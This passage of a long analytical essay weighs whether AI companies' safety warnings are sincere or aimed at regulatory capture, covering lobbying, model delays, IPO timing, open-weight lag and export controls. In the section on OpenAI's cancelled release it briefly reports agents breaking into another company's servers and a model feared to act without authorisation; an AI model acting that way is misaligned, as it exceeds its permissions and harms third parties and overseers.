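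Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) collects other objections. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks that the proposed waiting periods are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that regulators cannot approve models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably measure a model's future dangers. They fear "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture" in which companies carry on as before with official approval.

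Regulatory capture could produce tests that small companies cannot afford, as Sacks expects, or tests that dangerous models can pass, as Westover and Sheffield expect. Both could happen at once, since an expensive test that missed the worst dangers would keep out newcomers without making the leading companies any safer.

Mowshowitz supports audits and risk reports but doubts they would have much effect. He thinks Meta or xAI could meet the requirements without revealing much, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could too if they chose. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety document to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy. He also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

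Ramzanali and Lenhart object to the narrow scope of the proposals. They write that laws for a handful of frontier companies may be necessary, but that such laws would leave out the data, cloud computing and app stores that AI depends on. They want a new agency that would also promote competition and protect personal data. Large technology companies would find it harder to turn such an agency to their advantage than a testing regime, since the agency could reduce their power in several markets.

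### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying costs more than publishing an essay, and its details can show which rules a company would accept. OpenAI and Anthropic have quite different lobbying records.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk; signed the code of practice in 2025 | Signed the code of practice in 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Sought weaker enforcement, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
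| California, SB 53 (2025) | Did not endorse it; asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Endorsed it |
| Federal pre-emption of state laws | Asked the White House in 2025 for relief from state rules | Opposed a ten-year freeze in 2025; reportedly promoted a narrower draft in 2026 |

TIME magazine revealed OpenAI's European lobbying in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate to require licences. OpenAI could want strict rules for future models and lighter ones for GPT-3 without contradicting itself. But its lobbying is hard to reconcile with the claim that it wanted regulation of any sort in order to burden its rivals. Other companies welcomed regulation even less. Meta refused to sign the European code of practice, and Google signed it with reservations.

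California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic objected to letting the state enforce those plans before a model had caused harm. Two years later, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models in advance. He attributes changes in his position to growing evidence of risk, which is plausible after Mythos. But Anthropic resisted a milder form of advance enforcement when it was closer to becoming law.

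In 2025 a proposal in Congress would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei considered ten years too long for such a fast-moving technology and asked for a national transparency standard. The Senate defeated the proposal that July, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), which also finds that Congress has usually replaced state laws only when it had a federal rule to put in their place. Industries tend to accept such a rule when they fear a growing number of state laws more. A company can therefore ask for federal regulation mainly to get rid of state regulation, without any plan to exclude start-ups.

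Anthropic's lobbying in October 2026 compares poorly with Amodei's essays. Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. This was probably the bill Sacks attacked. If Bullock and Sacks both described it correctly, it would have covered many companies but given the government little power over the most dangerous models, which is close to what Stigler's theory predicts.

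Six weeks later, Amodei asked for nearly the reverse. He wrote, in the essay Mowshowitz quotes, that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should usually be free to go further. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every safety rule. Bullock does not believe Anthropic supported the October draft by mistake. He thinks its lobbying is consistent with a company that wants to pursue recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.

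People in the industry have also financed opposing political groups. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) were among the first backers of Leading the Future, which began in 2025 with more than $100 million and later opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman's donations were his own rather than OpenAI's, but they make his call for shared limits that November surprising. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls for rules that protect "Little Tech", the firm's name for start-ups. a16z has invested in many start-ups, so the best-funded opponents of regulation also have a financial interest in the outcome.

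Research on regulatory capture in AI policy has found more concern about weak rules than about strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies shaping the political agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. The study records the opinions of a small group and doesn't measure influence, but it suggests that regulatory capture can include preventing regulation altogether.

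In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use technical safety and privacy measures to avoid regulation. A company might process data in a way that puts it outside an existing privacy law, or promote its own safety tests so that regulators accept voluntary standards. If they are right, companies can use safety to avoid regulation as well as to obtain it. The White House accord fits this pattern better than Amodei's essays do, since it lets companies choose their own auditors and controls without giving anyone the power to stop them. The argument is about the political uses of safety measures, though, and a test that helps a company avoid a law may still find real dangers.

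Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles into law, preferably federal law, one of his top priorities. To test that promise, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that the company will oppose it, but says he would love to be wrong.

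## Evidence about the companies' motives

The fifth premise, that companies warn of danger to discourage competitors, is about the intentions of a few executives, which outsiders can only infer from the executives' words and actions. Bullock's test would be informative because supporting a strong bill could harm Anthropic's interests, whereas publishing an essay carries almost no such risk.

### What a warning and a delay can reveal

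A company's behaviour is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would be more likely to behave that way than an insincere one. Both kinds have reasons to warn, so a warning alone is weak evidence. A delay that loses sales is better evidence because it would be expensive for a company that did not believe its own warnings. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose a company is either sincere, and warns because it fears the danger, or strategic, and warns because it expects to gain. An observer starts at even odds. A sincere company issues a warning with probability 0.9 and a strategic one with probability 0.8. Once the company has warned, the chance that it is sincere is

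(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The company then delays a model. If a sincere company would do so with probability 0.4 and a strategic one with probability 0.1, the odds that the company is sincere rise fourfold, from 9:8 to 36:8. But if a company loses little by delaying, a strategic one might do so with probability 0.3, and the odds rise only to 12:8.

| What the company has done | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Chance that it is sincere |
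|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| Issued a warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Then delayed a model at real cost | 0.4 | 0.1 | 82% |
| Or then delayed a model cheaply | 0.4 | 0.3 | 60% |

A sceptic who initially put the chance of sincerity at 20% would raise it to only 53% after the warning and the expensive delay. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different estimates.

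"Strategic" here covers every self-interested motive, including advertising and a wish for favourable rules. The fifth premise concerns only one of these, deterrence, so evidence that a company is insincere does not show that it wants to frighten off competitors.

### Alexander's three arguments

Alexander's first argument against the corporate-plot theories is that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by the research project AI Impacts of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander also points to Hinton and Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for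 work on deep learning. The third, LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

The strongest objection is that researchers sharing the companies' worry makes the warnings more likely to be true but doesn't show why executives repeat them. A company looking for a respectable reason to ask for regulation would choose a danger that independent scientists already took seriously, much as Yandle's bootleggers benefit from the Baptists' sermons. The survey, as Alexander reports it, also measures how worried researchers are without comparing academics with company staff, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Its results are still hard to reconcile with the theory that companies invented the danger.

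Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies to protect. His best evidence is a 62-page record of a discussion on 27 October 2013 between Amodei and others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. In a podcast interview in July 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he described his fear of an arms race in which companies neglect safety. He wondered whether the organisations that joined the race "once they see how powerful AI is" could be made to cooperate, and said he hoped so.

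These dates are strong evidence, since Amodei cannot have adopted a belief in 2013 to protect a company that did not yet exist. The interview is also evidence against the idea that he wanted to deter other developers, because he expected AI's power to attract more of them and proposed cooperating with them.

But a sincere belief can later become commercially useful, and Amodei's record is not evidence of anyone else's sincerity. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. He recalled that Brockman kept returning to two questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Hedley's memory of old meetings is weak evidence of what Brockman thinks now, but it makes Alexander's argument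 about Amodei harder to extend to OpenAI.

Alexander's third argument is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events since 2023 partly support this. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos did not prevent the government from suspending Fable 5, and fear of superintelligence has led two members of Congress to propose banning it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports a related argument by the economist Alex Tabarrok, who thinks real regulatory capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people already distrust the industry.

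However, a strategy that looks foolish can still succeed. Anthropic warned of catastrophe for years and then held the largest initial public offering in history. It also promoted its October draft bill privately until someone leaked it, which is closer to Tabarrok's description of real capture than the public essays are.

Some journalists who distrust corporate claims believe the leaders are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, draws on years of "weighing corporate BS" and judges that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls its mission hypocritical. Shapira says that if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". If he is right, the company's example encourages developers it supposedly wants to deter.

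### Staff who left

Several people have risked or given up money to voice their fears about AI. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, even though he could have lost $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably forgoing millions of dollars, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit. He later put the chance of doom at 50% shortly after AI reaches human level.

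By the reasoning of the worked example, these departures are strong evidence that the people who left were sincere, but much weaker evidence about the executives who stayed, because each resignation removes a worried person from the company. Kokotajlo and Coxon are also among the companies' harshest critics. Their conduct does make it unlikely that fear of AI is purely a product of marketing.

Some worried researchers stayed at their companies. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has estimated a greater than 10% probability that AI could kill humans within a decade. Hubinger gave up less than Coxon did, since he kept his job, but his warning does not seem intended as advertising.

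### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He argued that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

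Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were following, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also put off the general release of some frontier models until it had better ways to detect and prevent misuse. Amodei described the results as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

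Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate of what delaying a model would cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the company's registration document for the flotation, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost nearly $800 million, less than 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand. This estimate leaves out any customers Anthropic might permanently lose to a faster competitor.

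Some of the work would also have been worthwhile for a company that cared only about profit. Better security protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale internal research will continue, which Amodei acknowledges will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

The most thorough sceptical account is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had also already told investors, in the version of its registration document filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" postponed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

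Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The release hold therefore covered only some models, and outsiders cannot know which of the held models Anthropic would otherwise have sold.

Anthropic's delay probably involved a sacrifice between the large and small ones in the worked example. The company gave up time it could have used to compete with OpenAI, but it chose the length of the delay and lost no existing product. The earlier restriction of Mythos may have been a larger sacrifice. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

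### OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release

OpenAI has also paused some of its work. In August 2026, it paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause in training the company's most capable models, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

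Giving up a planned release is a more visible loss than moving a private training date, because customers notice when a product doesn't appear. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. It worried that the model might act without authorisation, and few businesses would want to give such an agent access to their files. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's servers, so it might have paused the release even if it didn't care about the public.

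These acts are better evidence for the second premise than for any theory of motive. A company that stops training until it has stronger safeguards presumably believes its present ones are inadequate. These acts also give competitors time to catch up, so they are a poor deterrent.

### The dropped pledge and continued racing

The clearest evidence against Anthropic's sincerity is that it withdrew an unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

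A sincere company might drop the pledge if it concluded that pausing alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. A strategic company would drop it as soon as keeping it looked expensive. To continue the invented example, suppose a sincere company would abandon such a pledge with probability 0.3 and a strategic one with probability 0.6. An observer who was 82% confident of the company's sincerity after the expensive delay would then fall back to 69%, so the withdrawal wouldn't cancel the other evidence.

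Anthropic's conduct that spring was more cautious than its new policy. Amodei says the company began holding Mythos back the same month it dropped the pledge. The November delay did not depend on competitors' actions either, though Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

Anthropic has nevertheless continued to race. In a sample week in July, it used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work. Wang and Soni also report that its investor prospectus described a steady succession of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. From August to October, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration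 to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches.

Using AI to build better AI is close to the process Amodei wants to restrain. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration document that it is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with obligations on that scale would find a long pause very difficult, whatever its leaders believe.

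In his September essay, Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and argued that companies could slow down together without sacrificing commercial advantage. Anthropic's continued model releases are therefore consistent with what he promised. They show that the company prefers a slowdown in which it loses no ground to its competitors, but it would prefer that whether its motive was fear or greed.

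Racing is weak evidence for deterrence in any case, since spending on that scale also advertises the market to newcomers.

Critics also complain that Anthropic asks for less in private than in public. Tech Trenches trusts the October draft bill over Amodei's later essay because the draft was meant for congressional staff. But lobbyists may have asked for what they thought Congress would pass. Even if the draft shows what Anthropic wants, a company that wanted to keep out newcomers would have reason to lobby for the stricter law. This evidence therefore fits a wish to avoid oversight better than the fifth premise.

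### Warnings and share sales

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The flotation raised $81 billion, and the total later rose to $93.5 billion when the banks that ran the sale bought additional shares. Alberto notes that some critics had described Amodei's September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the flotation.

Tech Trenches lists other coincidences. On 1 June, Anthropic filed confidentially for its flotation, and three days later Clark co-wrote an essay about AI building itself. Amodei's September essay came ten days before a product launch, and his November essay came eleven days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches admits it has no proof that anyone planned the timing.

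With so many launches and financial events, some coincidences are inevitable. Between 1 June and 30 November, the confidential filing, the public filing, the flotation and three of the larger product launches took place on six different dates, and about half the days in that period fell within eleven days of at least one of them. If Anthropic had published three essays on random days, all three would have fallen that close about one time in eight. Including its smaller releases would make the coincidence even less surprising. A new model can also be an honest reason for a warning, if testing it has revealed a new danger.

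The warnings in the registration document reveal even less about motive. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks fill 93 of the document's 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jay Ritter, an expert on flotations, says companies going public commonly disclose many risks. Anthropic's list was unusually long. Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risks in the main body of an earlier version, compared with about 38 in SpaceX's prospectus. But a company has a legal incentive to disclose its risks whether or not its executives worry about them. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, this counts against the theory that the company uses warnings of catastrophe to attract investors, since they were the document's main readers.

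Amodei's share sale does not suggest that he was profiting from fear. Nairametrics' *Anthropic stock falls below $83 IPO price days after record debut* (2026) reports that he sold about 3.37 million shares for $280 million and kept nearly 239 million, including those held in trusts he controls. He therefore sold only about 1.4% of his holding. He received about $83 a share, the IPO price, so he did not benefit from the higher price at which trading opened. But a one-dollar change in the share price alters the value of his remaining shares by almost as much as he received from the sale, so he has an enormous financial interest in how investors see Anthropic.

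### The fall on 24 November

Anthropic's shares fell 6.5% to $81.91 on 24 November, the day Axios reported on employees' doubts about unreleased models. It was their first close below the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. Someone might conclude that safety warnings hurt a company's share price, so a company that issues them must be sincere.

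The fall had too many possible causes to support that conclusion. The Nasdaq index fell 1.5% the same day, amid doubts about spending on AI, and Anthropic's shares had already dropped in the two previous sessions. The evening before, a filing revealed that Amodei and his sister Daniela had each sold about $280 million of shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* also mentions competition from cheap open-weight models. The underwriters had already used their option to buy extra shares, which might otherwise have helped them support the price.

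Six days later, on the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. By the same reasoning, the rise would prove that caution is profitable and that Amodei might have been acting for profit. But the price had already recovered by about 12% before his essay appeared. Tech Trenches adds that the index provider MSCI was including Anthropic in its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

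Even if the Axios report had caused the entire fall, that would show only how investors reacted to anonymous employees. Executives decide whether to warn before they know how the market will respond, so their motives depend on the response they expect.

### Mixed motives and self-deception

The people who run AI companies may be both sincere and strategic. Alberto calls Amodei a true believer who is "mostly honest", and thinks he will also try to sway governments towards his own vision. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that really hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. Mixed motives explain that pattern without assuming that anyone is lying. An executive might worry about a model, welcome the attention his worry attracts, and notice that the law he favours would inconvenience a competitor.

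Self-deception is harder to detect. The founder of a company that exists to build AI safely has strong reasons to believe that this is possible and that his company should be among those doing it. He may hold both beliefs honestly but examine them less critically because his fortune and reputation depend on them. A self-deceived company would make small sacrifices, just as a sincere one would, so a six-week delay isn't evidence of one over the other. A delay long enough to lose the lead would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

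The fifth premise, as it stands, would also be false of a self-deceived leader, because he would not intend his warnings to discourage anyone. His interests could still influence which dangers he notices and which remedies seem reasonable. He might find it obvious, for example, that a newcomer's guardrails would be worse than his own.

Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI came to look impossible. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has not explained why he expects to recognise that moment, or why he would then act on it. A promise that depends on a leader's belief gives little protection if the leader has good reasons not to change his mind. Anthropic could reduce that problem by publishing in advance the test results that would make it stop, and by letting someone outside the company decide whether those results had occurred.

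## Whether warnings and restrictions have slowed outside research

The fourth premise is that warnings discourage outsiders from building similar systems. If it is true, there should be fewer new laboratories, a longer lag between the leaders and everyone else, less money for newcomers, and researchers leaving for other fields.

### How far outsiders trail the leaders

The lag is the best documented of these signs. Researchers usually measure it with open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which count as outsiders here because American firms issue most of the warnings.

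Researchers calculate an open-weight model's lag by counting the months between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. But Claude Fable 5 scored 60, so a model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the leader.

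Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The others come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Ability | Source | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | Published October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
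| Hacking | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The rise in the general lag from three months to four could be noise. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at 8 points on its index, but its range for a single model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, spans 11 points, from 148 to 159.

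AISI's range of 4 to 7 months combines two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also warns that future open models may not repeat the jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later overtook GLM-5.2 but was still far behind those American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

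The companies have warned about hacking more than about most other abilities, so if warnings deter developers, open models should be unusually far behind in hacking. Epoch's figures seem to fit, since open models lag further in hacking than in general ability. However, open models were also about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, which nobody has warned about, so a lag of this length can evidently occur without warnings.

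These measures may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag is almost twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers cannot have prepared for, as on public ones. The measures also start from a model's release, so they leave out models a company has not released. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, so during those months the best closed model was further ahead than the public could see.

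Over a longer period, open models' lag behind closed ones seems to have shortened. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, and finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by only four months, though it did not fully catch up. If the 2023 warnings slowed open developers, the effect did not last.

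### New laboratories, money and staff

Entrepreneurs have continued to found AI laboratories. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the French company Mistral also started that year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, whose name suggests that he took the warnings seriously and decided to build anyway. But the fourth premise is about people who considered starting a laboratory and gave up, and this list leaves them out.

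Some of the newcomers have become serious competitors. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in 2025. By August 2026, they considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

The largest companies have raised and committed large sums. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and investors bought its shares in record amounts despite its risk warnings. This shows that investors still want to fund AI, but not that they will still fund newcomers. If warnings lead them to back whichever company looks safest, as the analyst Harrison Rolfes suggested, start-ups could struggle to raise money even as the leading companies raise more. The share of investment going to young laboratories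 would be a better measure than the total.

The researchers who resigned over safety, such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, left OpenAI and Anthropic, so their departures reduced staff at the leading companies rather than at outside groups. A few resignations are also weak evidence about a field that employs many thousands of people.

None of these measures isolates the effect of warnings. If open-weight developers trail by four months but would have trailed by only two without warnings, then the warnings delayed them by two months, even though the lag looks short. The lag could also grow because the leaders sped up, as METR believes Anthropic has, even if no outsider slowed down.

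Chips, money and secrecy further complicate the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well, with 148 points to GPT-5's 150. Moonshot might have caught up sooner with more chips, or if OpenAI had published its methods, regardless of whether Altman's warnings frightened Moonshot's founders.

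Interviews with people who decided not to build AI systems would provide better evidence, as would comparing start-up funding just before and after an unexpected warning.

### How governments and rivals responded

Warnings can also slow outsiders indirectly by persuading governments to act. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace, saying "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. He added that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that Vice President Vance found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse".

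The administration introduced a voluntary framework for assessing how dangerous some closed models' hacking abilities are, but it has reportedly left out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If that remains true, the framework burdens the companies that issue warnings more than the outsiders they are accused of trying to stop.

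Of the responses, China's came closest to the five-premise argument, but with countries in place of companies. The state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" that would use "regulatory monopolies" to restrain China's AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". That inference was odd, because Amodei is a private citizen and the US president had just rejected his plan. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026).

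*China Daily*, another state newspaper, compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It said the American companies wanted to slow China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors excited. These newspapers speak for a government with an interest in the outcome. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* notes that Chinese regulators also say AI may go beyond human control. China objected more to being excluded than to the idea that AI is dangerous.

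The warnings do not appear to have made China more hesitant. That same weekend, it proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, and the *Global Times* boasted of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, according to The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*.

Established rivals also kept releasing models. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as released on 19 May 2026, six weeks after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous for the public. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay in September, but TechRadar noted that none of the plan's supporters had named a model they would delay because of it. Anthropic was the first to postpone work in line with the plan, two months later. Google is hardly an outsider, but if a warning cannot slow a rival whose chief executive agrees with it, it is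 unlikely to slow developers who think it is a trick.

### Restrictions aimed at outsiders

Warnings slow only people who take them seriously, but the leading companies have also imposed or supported restrictions that can slow outsiders whether or not they believe the warnings. There are both safety and competitive reasons for each restriction.

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI has long had a similar ban on using its models' output. The safety argument for these bans is that a developer with weak guardrails should not get help from a powerful model. But the bans apply equally to a competitor with excellent guardrails, so a desire to limit competition explains their scope better than safety does. They are hard to enforce against a company abroad that opens accounts under other names.

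One breach of these terms that draws complaints is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This can give the copy some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the research cost. Amodei has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and asked the US government to crack down. The safety argument for a crackdown is that a copy can acquire the original's skills without its guardrails. For example, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block it from developing exploits. There is also a competitive argument, that cheap copies take customers. According to Tom's Hardware, many users have been switching from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

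The Decoder says distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than its other abilities might suggest. This could have happened if that model's guardrails withheld the hacking answers Kimi K3 needed to learn from. In that case, guardrails against misuse would also slow competitors, whether or not the developer intended this.

Chip export controls probably have more effect than any contract. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. He also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five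 years.

Amodei says openly that he wants to slow some outsiders, but by cutting off their supplies instead of frightening them. The safety argument is that a larger lead would let American companies spend longer on precautions. Amodei also considers a Chinese lead a grave danger in itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University sees a competitive motive, telling the *Global Times* that Chinese open models threaten Anthropic on cost and performance and that Amodei wants to protect his company's advantage. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, finds it contradictory to ask China for cooperation while trying to hold it back. A country that is behind might negotiate more seriously, but it might also conclude that any agreement would lock in its disadvantage.

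The effect of chip controls is as hard to isolate as that of warnings, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be with all the chips they wanted. A four-month lag does not rule out that the controls slowed them considerably, so DeepSeek and Kimi K3 do not prove that the controls have failed, contrary to what *China Daily* argues.

Leading developers also publish less than they used to. An AI researcher wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that almost everything involved in building ChatGPT was in published research, and that competitors had already replicated the process. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training methods from its March 2023 technical report, citing both safety and competition. Epoch AI has no estimate of the computing power used to train several leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Secrecy keeps dangerous techniques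 from reckless developers, but it also means careful developers have to rediscover them, and it makes a company's safety claims harder to check.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

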